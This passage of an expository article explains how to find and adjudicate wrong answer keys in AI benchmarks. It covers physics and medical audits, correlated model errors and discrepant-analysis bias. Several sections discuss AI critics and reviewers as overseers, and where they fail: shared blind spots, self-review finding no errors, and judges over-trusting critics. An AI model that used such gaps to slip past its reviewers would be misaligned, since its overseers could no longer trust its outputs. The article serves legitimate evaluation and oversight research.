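| Question | Weak models that match the key | Strong models that match the key | Δℓ |
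|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with a right key | 10 of 40 | 25 of 40 | −0.07 |
| Wrong key | 10 of 40 | 0 of 40 | +0.10 |
| Too hard for every model | 10 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 0 |

On the question with the wrong key, a falling curve can fit both groups exactly, with 25% for the weak models and 0% for the strong ones. A rising curve cannot be lower for strong models than for weak ones, so its best fit is a flat line at 12.5%, the average of the two groups. That fit makes the observed results about 2,100 times less probable than the falling curve does. The natural log of that ratio, divided by the 80 models, gives the 0.10 in the table. On the question that is too hard for everyone, both curves can stay flat at 25% and fit equally well. A key looks suspicious when weak models match it more often than strong ones, and difficulty alone does not produce that pattern.

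### What the method found

Land and Bikel applied this to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four are preference benchmarks, in which each item is a prompt with two or more AI-written replies, and the best one is marked in the key. The other three are multiple-choice tests in mathematics and science. The panel had 114 models released between 2023 and 2026, chosen so that no two had nearly the same pattern of successes and failures.

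They estimated the models' abilities only from items on which generally better models did better, so that the worst answer keys would not distort the ability scale. Then they held the abilities fixed and fitted the curves for each item. The falling curve fit best on 874 items, about 5% of those they fitted.

Precision was 98% among the 100 most suspect items and 95% among the top 200. One of the flagged questions asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key has 150, as if one of them ate a single apple a day, and the right answer, 240, is not among the options. Another asks for the length of the curved path that prey follows after a hawk drops it. The right answer is 209.1 metres, but the key became 198.7 when MMLU-Pro's makers turned the problem into a multiple-choice question.

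The 95% precision excludes items that have no single best answer. More importantly, a language model decided which keys were wrong. GPT-5.4 made each decision after reading up to three models' arguments for the key and up to three for the leading alternative. The method flags items on which strong models reject the key. If strong models share a misconception, GPT-5.4, itself a strong model, may share it too and confirm flags that are wrong, which would make the measured precision too high.

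GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 test-takers, but the ranking hardly changed when Land and Bikel removed it from the panel. They also reviewed the most suspect items by hand, except those in the science test GPQA Diamond. GPT-5.4 had detected many real faults, though it sometimes endorsed a key when the choice was a matter of taste. The manual review makes it unlikely that the list is mostly wrong, but it does not confirm the 95% rate.

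GPT-5.4's verdicts also allow a rough estimate of recall. It classified 81% of the 874 flagged items (about 710) and 3% of the unflagged ones (about 550) as mislabelled or a matter of taste. By this standard, the method found somewhat more than half of the defective items. Reviewers who go beyond the top 200 find more of the defective items but also meet more false alarms and debatable cases.

Items on which every model gives the same answer can't help separate weak models from strong ones, so Land and Bikel left them out of the fit. Most were items that every model got right, but on 27, every model except the specialised reward models (which score replies instead of writing them) gave a different answer from the key. The two researchers checked these by hand and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be matters of taste. In several of the mislabelled items, the reply marked correct was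 a one-sentence summary of a recipe or program, while the other reply contained the recipe or program itself. Nearly all 27 came from preference benchmarks with only two replies to choose from, where any models that disagree with the key must give the same answer.

GPQA Diamond shows how the method can go wrong. It consists of graduate-level questions whose wrong options experts wrote to look plausible. Six of the 165 questions had a positive Δℓ. Land and Bikel could not judge the questions without specialists, so they assumed that all the keys were right and counted these six as false alarms. Weak models had answered them almost at random, while stronger ones had converged on a tempting wrong option. This produces the same falling curve as a wrong key, and analyzing the answers cannot tell the two apart. Some of the six keys may also be wrong, since nobody rechecked them.

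A simpler method, ranking the items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key, did nearly as well. Its precision in the top 200 was 91.5%, against 95% for the fitted curves. The advantage of the fitted curves also depends on having a large panel. Their precision in the top 100 was still 97% with 57 models, but it fell to 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With seven models, simply counting disagreements did slightly better, at 75%.

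### Agreement and correctness

Methods that use models' answers assume that strong models rarely make the same mistake. If mistakes were independent, twelve models that are each wrong on one question in ten would all miss about one question in a trillion. But models learn from much of the same text, and some are built on one another, so their mistakes are far from independent.

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) measured how often InternVL3-8B, Ristretto-3B and gpt-5-nano chose the same wrong answers on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 four-option questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they had chosen the same option in 64 to 74% of cases. The figure was 26 to 27% when the answers were shuffled across the questions, which keeps a model's general preference for certain options but breaks the link to the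 content.

Errors in the answer key may account for part of this overlap. An answer counts as wrong if it differs from the key, so when the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing a mistake. The 64 to 74% is therefore an upper estimate of how often the models share a real mistake. But the gap is large, and the key would need a great many errors to explain all of it.

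On 134 MMStar questions, every model with a readable answer chose the same option, but the answer key gave a different one. Degtiarev and colleagues call these "candidates" and leave human reviewers to decide whether the key is wrong. In 17 of these cases, only two of the three models had given a readable answer, which makes unanimity easier. An earlier version of the software had also filled in some of the models' answers from the key, and the number of unanimous conflicts rose elevenfold when they fixed this.

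Bradley found the same tendency in a much larger panel of 37 models. On MMLU-Pro questions that both models in a pair missed, each of the 666 pairs agreed on a wrong option more often than independent guessing would produce. Each model added to a panel therefore provides less evidence than an independent vote would.

Repeated answers from one model are even weaker evidence that a label is wrong. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions 1,200 times each, without the accompanying passages and with the options in random order. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that the general language models were wrong on 17.8 to 21.5% of the questions for which they chose the same option in eight different orders. Reordering the options exposes a preference for a position in the list, but a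 model with a mistaken belief can still choose the same wrong answer every time.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) provides a larger test, in medicine. It studied a system in which eight "candidates", all samples from one model, answer a medical question and, if they disagree, look up evidence and answer again. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. On the exam benchmark MedQA, the candidates agreed in the first round on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong according to the key.

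The error rate among unanimous answers rose with the difficulty of the questions. It was 17.7% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, 22.3% on MedMCQA and 79.0% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions. A different model, trained for medical reasoning, had a lower rate of 6.2% on MedQA. These figures show that eight matching answers from one model can all repeat the same mistake, but they provide little evidence of how often several independently built models would be wrong together.

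These results are compatible with the 63 wrong keys out of 63 on MMLU. How often the key is wrong in a conflict depends on how common wrong keys are compared with mistakes that all the models share. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and that all the models agree on a different answer for 40% of these, the rate Yue and Vance found for known errors. That gives 12 conflicts in which the key is wrong. If the models all make the same mistake on one in 1,000 of the questions with a right key, there is about one conflict in which the key is right, so the key is wrong in 12 of 13 conflicts. If they share a mistake on 3% of those questions, there are about 29 conflicts in which the key is right, so the key is wrong in only 12 of 41.

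Strong models on an undergraduate exam are probably close to the first situation, while a small model sampled eight times on expert-level medicine is well into the second. Precision measured on one benchmark therefore doesn't carry over to a harder benchmark or a weaker panel. Before relying on the conflicts in a new setting, evaluators can have experts check a random sample to estimate the precision there.

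Wang and colleagues also tried to separate right unanimous answers from wrong ones by challenging them. The system searched for documents containing evidence against the shared answer, and the model then answered eight more times with those documents in view. The majority answer changed in 14.0 to 26.5% of cases where it was wrong, depending on the benchmark, and in 3.3 to 5.5% of cases where it was right. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without giving it any documents, changed none of the 746 answers on MedQA.

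An evaluator could use such a challenge to review the candidates that survive it first. This would remove only some of the false candidates, though, because about three-quarters or more of the wrong answers survived the challenge.

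## Deciding whether the model or the reference is wrong

A flagged item is only a suspected error until someone adjudicates it by deciding whether the question, the reference answer, the scorer or the model is at fault. Reviewers have based these decisions on evidence ranging from a few lines of algebra to another language model's opinion, and these kinds of evidence differ greatly in what they can prove.

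### The protocol

In their physics audit, Ansari and colleagues had reviewers answer three questions in a fixed order, which suits most other references too:

1. Is the question well posed? A reader must be able to find or infer everything that the intended answer depends on.
2. Is the reference answer right?
3. Is the model's answer equivalent to the reference answer?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is "no", the case is a benchmark error, their term for both reference errors and ambiguous items. Otherwise, the third question determines whether the case is a grader error or a model error.

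The rope problem from the benchmark PHYBench requires all three steps. Three equal balls touch each other on a smooth table, a rope ties them together at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope.

A reviewer can derive the answer without looking at the key. The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the force N between the top ball and each lower one leans away from the vertical by an angle with cosine √(2/3) and sine 1/√3. The vertical parts of the three forces carry the top ball's weight, so 3N√(2/3) = P and N = P/√6. The horizontal part pushes each lower ball outwards with a force of N/√3, or P/(3√2). The rope pulls each lower ball in two directions 60° apart, which adds up to an inward pull of √3T. Setting the outward and inward forces equal gives:

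T = P/(3√6) = (√6/18)P ≈ 0.136P

The first form is GPT-5.6-Sol's and the second is the answer key's. PHYBench's scorer compares how formulas are written, so the zero it gave the model was a grader error.

The derivation assumes that the balls do not rub against each other and that the rope was not already tight before the fourth ball went on. The problem states neither. Under the audit's rule, a missing assumption is a defect only if the intended answer depends on it and a reader cannot infer it unambiguously. Physics students routinely make both assumptions, so leaving them out is not a defect. A question from another benchmark, CritPt, is defective under the same rule. It asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two common spin conventions it uses, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

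Outside mathematics, equivalence is often a matter of degree. In *From Small to Large*, an outside expert checked 50 verdicts by an automatic judge of medical answers and agreed with 49. The expert rated the remaining verdict borderline because the model had named DNA damage in general, while the answer key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA.

The same steps work for answers the scorer accepted. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tests in which models operate software tools, annotators read the full record of each flagged run and counted wrongly passed runs separately from wrongly failed ones.

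### What each kind of evidence can settle

| Evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A derivation or computation anyone can repeat | Whether an answer follows from stated assumptions | Whether those assumptions are what the question means |
| An independent measurement | Whether a label fits the thing it describes | Cases in which the measurement itself is wrong |
| A later outcome | Whether a forecast or diagnosis held up | Whether the label was reasonable when someone gave it |
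| An expert panel | What a term means in a field, and which answers are defensible | Mistakes that the whole field shares |
| Another model | Which items deserve a closer look | Mistakes that models share |

A computation is the strongest evidence where it applies, because a sceptic can repeat it. One question from Humanity's Last Exam concerns the angles between stars as two observers see them. It asks for the ratio of two values of 1 − cos θ, and the reference answer was −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio cannot be negative and the reference must be wrong. The correct answer is 2 − √2. According to the physicist who reviewed it, the reference solution used the correct formula but made an error in the final arithmetic.

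A computation can also check a whole reference at once. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined 300 tax questions whose reference answers came from a program. Under the written instructions, a certain line of the calculation could not fall below zero, but the program omitted this rule. Adding the rule changed 27 of the 300 answers.

Sometimes arithmetic can show that two amounts in a reference conflict, but not which one is legally correct. On a second benchmark, about property that debtors can protect from creditors, the same audit found a final reference answer of $8,200 that exceeded the maximum given elsewhere in the reference.

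For a diagnosis, the best evidence usually comes from outside the item. In the dental studies, inspecting the tissue showed whether a lesion was there, which readers could not establish by discussing the same X-ray. Later outcomes can also help, though events in the meantime may have affected them.

Reviewers should record their evidence beside each verdict. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) warns that the reported numbers look the same whether an audit found no problem or did not check the right thing.

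### The physics audit

Ansari and colleagues audited six physics benchmarks to find out why leading models scored poorly on such benchmarks when physicists found the models capable in practice. Three of the six (PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics) consist mostly of existing exercises and exam questions. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (the theory of condensed matter, such as solids) and CritPt (research-level problems).

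Faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, one specialist reviewed each question and repaired it where possible. The specialist was asked to outline an approach before reading any reference solution. For the other four benchmarks, physics PhD students reviewed the 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and the team removed the defective ones before testing the models again.

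| Benchmark | Cases reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | GPT-5.6-Sol's score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 failures | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 failures | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 failures | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 98 failures | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 questions | 30 | Unknown | 2 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
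| CritPt | 56 of 70 questions | 21 | Unknown | 5 | 32.3% → 87.5% |

On the three benchmarks from public sources, 148 of the 152 failures were benchmark or grader errors. Some were obvious, such as a PRISM-Physics question that asks how long an electron was in flight but gives only three answer options and no distance, speed or timing. GPT-5.6-Sol was marked wrong for answering that the information was insufficient to determine the time.

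The jump on HLE-Physics is hard to interpret because the team removed 86 questions, all of which GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and removing failures raises a score by itself. CMT-Benchmark allows a cleaner comparison because specialists reviewed every question regardless of how the model had answered, repaired 29 and dropped only one. The scorer also stayed the same, so the rise from 61.0% to 87.2% comes mainly from the repairs.

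A repair could produce an answer that differed from both the original key and the model's answer. One CMT-Benchmark question asks which of four statements about a quantum model of magnetism are true. The key had *a* and *c*, while GPT-5.6-Sol chose *a* and *b*. The specialist added several assumptions that the question had left unstated and concluded that *a*, *b* and *c* were all true. GPT-5.6-Sol chose all three when given the repaired version.

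Two expert reviewers independently classified 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on 56 of them (29%), which a third review settled. In 34 of the 56, they disagreed only about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. If the remaining verdicts stand, model errors would account for at most 34 of the 250 failures, even if the model was at fault in all 22 disputed cases. The finding that most failures were not the model's fault is therefore more certain than the split between benchmark and grader errors.

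However, the reviewers also read an AI-generated preliminary review of each case. Two reviewers may agree because they read the same review, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement reached without it.

The corrected benchmarks also exposed real mistakes by the model. The answer to one HLE-Physics question is the sum of three symmetry factors, which physicists use when adding up the contributions of different diagrams. On all four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, then added their reciprocals instead of the factors. In a PHYBench question about light from a sodium lamp, it used the one wavelength it was supposed to exclude, again on all four attempts. The reference was right in both cases, and a reviewer who trusted the model's generally good physics could easily have missed either error.

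### Why the CritPt score rose

CritPt's score rose from 32.3% to 87.5%, but most of the rise came before experts had repaired any bad questions.

The lower figure comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks on new models. It ran all 70 problems without an agent harness (software that lets a model work in steps with tools) and graded the answers on a server maintained by the benchmark's makers. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the answer formats as Python functions, symbolic expressions and numbers.

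Ansari and colleagues changed several things at once. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol tools and had a language model judge its answers. The official solutions are secret, so the physicists derived new ones. The team had enough specialists for only 56 of the 70 problems.

| Stage | Problems | Wording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 70 | Original | 32.3% |
| Physics audit, before repairs | 56 | Original | 82.6% |
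| Physics audit, after repairs | 54 | Repaired where necessary | 87.5% |

About 50 of the 55 points therefore came from the change in evaluation, and about five from repairing 19 problems and dropping two. The choice of problems explains little of the 50 points, because even if all the correct answers that Artificial Analysis counted had been on the 56 audited problems, the score on those would have been only about 40%. At least 42 points must come from other differences, chiefly the tools, the new solutions and the new judge.

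Ansari and colleagues suspect that the official grader made errors like those they found on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. That is plausible, but a model with tools may also solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations, so the 50 points may not all come from correct answers that the official grader rejected.

The new reference solutions also have a weakness, because each depends on one specialist, who was allowed to use AI tools. If a physicist and a model independently reach the same complicated formula, both are probably right, but a match is weaker evidence if the physicist had help from a similar model.

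Some of CritPt's questions were faulty despite unusually careful review. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that experts spent more than 40 hours on average reviewing each challenge, yet the audit found defects in 21 of 56. Anthropic separately obtained expert corrections to 31 problem statements, and the benchmark's makers have since released a revised dataset.

### Reviewers who know less than the model

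The physicists could check most answers by deriving them. Many reviewers can't do this, and the problem grows as models improve. One early attempt to help reviewers used a critic model, which reads an answer and points out possible mistakes for a person to check.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's version, CriticGPT. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded them, so there was a known fault to look for. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other programmers from the same pool did. Those programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but they wrote shorter reviews than CriticGPT and sometimes did not know the libraries involved.

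OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human annotator had rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

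The comparison shows that the critic found many faults the first annotator had missed. The fourfold difference doesn't measure how much critiques help people notice faults, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. Reviewers may also have accepted some criticisms because they sounded convincing. In about three-quarters of the flagged cases, the reviewer did not find a problem that serious.

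CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Programmers who worked with it reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone and wrote more thorough reviews than programmers without it. They often deleted its comments, so they were not simply copying its reviews.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the humans were right on 71.3% and the checker on 60.5%. Leaving only those sentences to the humans raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People who are less accurate than a model overall can therefore still improve the result if they judge the cases where the model's confidence is lowest.

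Jain and colleagues then showed raters different parts of the AI checker's work on those difficult sentences. Search results and quotations helped when the checker's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. With this help, combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, raters did worse than they would have alone. Once raters had more practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing everything, including the checker's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy.

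These results suggest that an adjudicator should see the sources or calculations an AI reviewer found before seeing its conclusion. They also raise some concern about the preliminary reviews in the physics audit, although physicists assessing their own field may be harder to sway than online raters checking facts.

Reviewers also need to check what a critic claims. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model solved programming tasks or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Tests and hidden solutions established whether the strong model's solution was correct. In three of five pairings, the critic made the judge more accurate, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong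 solutions. Those judges also tended to treat the critic's objections as evidence in themselves, and checked less themselves than they had without a critic.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests running a trial before any audit. The trial would test whether the critic does better than the reviewer on cases with known answers, and whether the reviewer checks the critic's claims. Extra rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one critique may be enough.

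A critic doesn't always have to be stronger than the model it criticises. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) used weaker models as critics in training stronger ones, on the grounds that a critic may give useful feedback without being able to solve or judge the whole task. In the question about the stars, for example, someone who has never studied relativity can still notice that the ratio cannot be negative.

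### When the reviewers are models too

The medical audit in *From Small to Large* (November 2026) covered 612 answer keys. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 136 of them without seeing the other models' answers or knowing how each question had been selected. The second reviewer then tried to defend the flagged keys, and 125 of the flags stood.

| Type of flag that stood | All twelve models missed it (107 questions) | Leading models disagreed (445 questions) | Total |
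|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Outdated key | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Equally defensible alternative | 22 | 15 | 37 |
| Ambiguous or flawed question | 24 | 39 | 63 |

The other 60 questions had no flags. Four-fifths of the upheld flags were for ambiguity or a defensible alternative, which are harder to verify than an incorrect drug dose or anatomical term.

Removing all 125 questions raised each model's accuracy by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two models that had been tied no longer were.

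The medical audit is stricter than the physics audit in one way, since the physics reviewers saw the model's response from the start. But the medical audit relies entirely on models. Its second reviewer upheld 92% of the flags, which is reassuring only if that reviewer was able to challenge them. Instructing it to defend the key may not be enough, since merely telling a model to play devil's advocate had no effect in Wang and colleagues' test on MedQA.

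On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models chose the same answer. The flag was upheld on 59 of these, and on 45 the second reviewer's own answer matched the models' choice. The models may have been right, or the reviewer may have made the same mistake, a possibility *From Small to Large* acknowledges.

Shared mistakes are a particular concern when a model reviews its own work. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small feasibility study in which an AI examined its own critique of a conference paper, detected no failures and gave a rating of 8. Four people working from the same critique gave ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6. One paper proves little, but the example shows why a model finding no errors in its own work is weak evidence that there are none.

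OpenAI has more data from Codex, its programming system, in which the same underlying model writes and reviews code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that programmers changed their code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written submissions and 46% of its comments on code written entirely by Codex. In a separate test on bugs people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a larger share of those in human-written code.

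Trębacz and colleagues see no sign that oversight has weakened meaningfully. Both gaps are in the direction that shared blind spots would produce, though Codex's bugs may just be harder to find. Neither test can detect a bug that the reviewer and the humans all missed. A code change is also imperfect evidence that a comment was right, since a programmer can follow bad advice.

The reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole code repository and run programs instead of relying only on its own judgment. OpenAI adds that using the reviewer internally exposed inconsistencies in evaluation datasets the company had trusted.

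*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) includes a direct check for shared mistakes. It audited test suites for programming-contest problems, then re-examined all 589 of its findings. For programs that gave wrong answers, a model wrote a fresh solution from the problem statement without seeing the faulty code, and the researchers compared the outputs. On one problem, the fresh solution misread the statement in the same way as the faulty programs, so their outputs matched. A brute-force calculation, done in two separate ways, showed that both were wrong.

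## Why checking only the disagreements gives biased results

Reviewers usually check only the items where the model and the reference disagree. Each time they side with the model, its score rises, but any errors it shares with the reference still count as correct. If there are any shared errors, the resulting score will be too high even if the reviewers make no mistakes.

### Discrepant analysis

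Medical laboratories faced this problem in the 1990s with new tests for chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted infection. The older standard was culture, growing the bacterium from a patient's sample. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* explains that culture is thought to give few false positives but to miss some infections. The new tests detect the bacterium's DNA and are probably more sensitive, so comparing them with culture alone can count real infections as false positives.

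Laboratories tried to correct for this with discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) describes the procedure. A laboratory runs the new test and the old standard on every specimen, and uses a third, confirmatory test only where the two disagree. If the third test contradicts the old standard, the laboratory changes the old result and recalculates the new test's accuracy.

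Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, criticised the use of this technique for the chlamydia tests. Hadgu's later paper, *Discrepant analysis* (1999), uses a typical published example to show that the technique can overstate both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people a test correctly clears) by enough to matter to doctors. Hadgu also argued on principle that a new test should play no part in deciding who has the disease. In discrepant analysis, the new test's results help determine which specimens are checked again.

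The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the same view in its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, where it called the technique "just a more complicated wrong solution". Its example has 220 patients, 51 of them with the disease. The new test and the old standard agree on 211 patients and disagree on nine, and a perfect third test agrees with the new test on eight of the nine. After the laboratory corrects those eight old results, the new test seems to find 45 of 46 cases, or 97.8%. It actually finds 44 of 51, or 86.3%. The laboratory overlooks six sick patients because both tests were negative, and it counts one healthy patient as sick because both were positive.

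Laboratories still investigate disagreements, but they can report the findings separately from the accuracy figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infections in joint fluid, reports follow-up tests on the specimens with conflicting results without changing the original accuracy figures.

### An example with 1,000 items

Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The reference is right on 95% of them and the model on 90%. A reviewer who never makes a mistake checks every disagreement. The result depends on how many errors the model and the reference share.

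| | Independent errors | 30 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 880 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 30 |
| Only the reference wrong | 45 | 20 |
| Only the model wrong | 95 | 70 |
| Raw score | 86% | 91% |
| Score after the review | 90.5% | 93% |
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |

With independent errors, the review works well. The model gains credit for 45 more questions, and the five shared errors leave its score only half a point too high. With 30 shared errors, the review makes the score less accurate, moving it from one point too high to three points too high. The reviewer also finds only 20 of the 50 wrong labels, so the reference looks much more accurate than it is.

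The reviewed score equals the model's true accuracy plus the share of items on which it and the reference make the same mistake. The raw score is lower than the reviewed score by the share of items on which only the reference is wrong. The review therefore brings the score closer to the truth only if the model shares fewer than a third of the reference's errors, which here means at most 16 of the 50. In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) found the same kind of uncertainty in medical testing, where discrepant analysis always raises the estimates but can move them either closer to the truth or further from it.

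A poor reviewer can produce an even higher score than a perfect one. The FDA notes that tossing a coin instead of running the third test would still raise agreement, because results can move from disagreement to agreement but never back. In the example with 30 shared errors, coin tosses would on average settle half of the 90 disputed questions in the model's favor, for a score of 95.5%.

The bias can also reverse a ranking. A model that is truly right 92% of the time, with errors independent of the reference's, would score 92.4% after a review of its own disagreements, behind the 90% model with 30 shared errors. Evaluators can reduce this bias by pooling the disagreements of several models and rescoring every model with all the corrections, since a wrong label then escapes review only if every model repeats it. Vendrow and colleagues did something close to this when they inspected each question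 that at least one of several models had missed.

Checking the disagreements shows which side is right more often, but it can exaggerate the difference. If the model makes 100 errors and the reference makes 50, with 30 shared, then the model alone is wrong on 70 questions and the reference alone on 20. These counts correctly show that the reference is more accurate, but they suggest that the model makes 3.5 times as many errors when it makes only twice as many.

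On questions with more than two possible answers, checking disagreements misses mistakes only when the model and the human reference give the same wrong answer, because two different wrong answers count as a disagreement and go to the reviewer.

### Verification bias

Verification bias is a related problem, and people easily confuse the two. It arises when a test's result affects whether a patient gets the definitive examination. Doctors are reluctant, for example, to order a biopsy for someone whose screening test was negative. If researchers then calculate the test's accuracy from the examined patients alone, they leave out most of the cases the test missed.

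Suppose a screening test finds 80 of 100 sick patients and correctly clears 810 of 900 healthy ones. Doctors then examine everyone with a positive result and one in ten of those with a negative result. The examined patients include all 80 sick people the test found but only two of the 20 it missed, so its sensitivity appears to be 98% instead of 80%. They also include all 90 false alarms but only 81 of the 810 healthy people the test cleared, so its specificity appears to be 47% instead of 90%.

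With verification bias, unchecked patients drop out of the calculation, while in discrepant analysis they stay in and the laboratory assumes that both tests were right about them. The terms overlap in practice, though. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a work on evidence in laboratory medicine, brings up discrepant testing in its discussion of verification bias.

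Verification bias is fairly simple to correct if researchers know how doctors chose whom to examine. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes an early method by Begg and Greenes that uses the examined patients with a given test result to estimate how many unexamined patients with that result have the disease. In the example, each examined patient with a negative result counts as ten, which restores the full counts of 20 missed cases and 810 correctly cleared patients. The correction fails if doctors also considered symptoms and the calculation does not, because the examined patients are then not typical of the rest.

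### What recent audits left unchecked

On four of its six benchmarks, the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues covered 250 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed and none of the 252 it had passed. On CMT-Benchmark, specialists checked all 50 questions and found 30 defective. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol had failed only 14 of the 50 on all four attempts, so it had matched the original key at least once on at least 16 of the defective questions. A review of consistent failures would have skipped those 16. The model did not necessarily share the key's errors on them, since some defective questions only lacked an assumption, and the model may have guessed the one their writers intended.

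A study of brain tumour classification also re-evaluated only the cases where the model and the original diagnosis disagreed, which leaves out any tumour that both put in the same wrong class.

The medical audit in *From Small to Large* did include some agreements. Its AI auditor checked 60 random questions that every model had solved and flagged none. However, if 5% of such questions were defective, a random sample of 60 would still contain no defective ones about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). So even if the auditor makes no mistakes, the result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. The upper limit after a clean sample is roughly three divided by the number of items checked, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean items.

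### Checking a sample of the agreements

Reviewers can remove the bias without checking every case. According to the FDA, an unbiased estimate requires a third test good enough to serve as the reference standard, and the laboratory must apply it to at least some of the cases where the first two tests agree. Reviewers can draw a random sample from each group of cases. Hawkins and colleagues worked out how to combine the results by weighting each checked case by the number of cases it represents.

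In the example with 30 shared errors, the model and the reference agree on 910 questions. Reviewers check all 90 disagreements and a random 200 of the agreements, so each sampled agreement stands for 910/200, or 4.55, questions. Suppose they find seven shared errors in the sample. That gives an estimate of about 32 among all the agreements, and the model's estimated accuracy is:

(910 − 32 + 20) / 1,000 = 89.8%

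The 20 are the disputed questions where the reference was wrong and the model was right. This estimate has a sampling error of about two points either way, so it is much less precise than the 93% seems to be, but it is no longer biased. The reviewers checked 290 questions instead of 1,000.

The weighting is necessary because the reviewers checked disagreements at a much higher rate than agreements. They found 27 wrong labels among the 290 questions they checked, or 9.3%, which is too high an estimate for the whole set. After weighting, the estimate is 52 in 1,000, or 5.2%, close to the true 5%.

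Hawkins and colleagues give a medical example with invented figures for 3,000 specimens. The new test has a sensitivity of 90% when measured against the old standard. Checking 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of old and new test results, then weighting them, gives 95.6%. This takes 800 confirmatory tests instead of about 1,450 for the same precision. Checking only the disagreements would have given about 98.6%, which is too high but, in this case, closer to the truth than the uncorrected 90%.

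Reviewers should not know which items the model and the answer key agree on, because they may approve those items after a quick look, and the sample will appear to have fewer errors than it does. Evaluators can prevent this by shuffling agreements and disagreements together and hiding the model's answers. *From Small to Large* did both. The physics reviewers saw the model's responses, so adding a sample of questions the model had passed would not by itself have made their review blind.

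A random sample is also useful before anyone has scored a model. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) tests decisions based on the health records of obstetric and gynaecological patients. Three doctors who had not helped build the benchmark checked a random 100 of its 1,500 items and found 96 reference answers right, one wrong and three uncertain. From this, the paper estimates that fewer than 5% of all the reference answers are clearly wrong. That upper limit would rise to about 9% if the three uncertain answers were also wrong.

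Sampling can't make up for a reviewer who shares the mistake, because the weighting extends the reviewer's wrong verdicts to the unchecked items.

### Estimating accuracy without a gold standard

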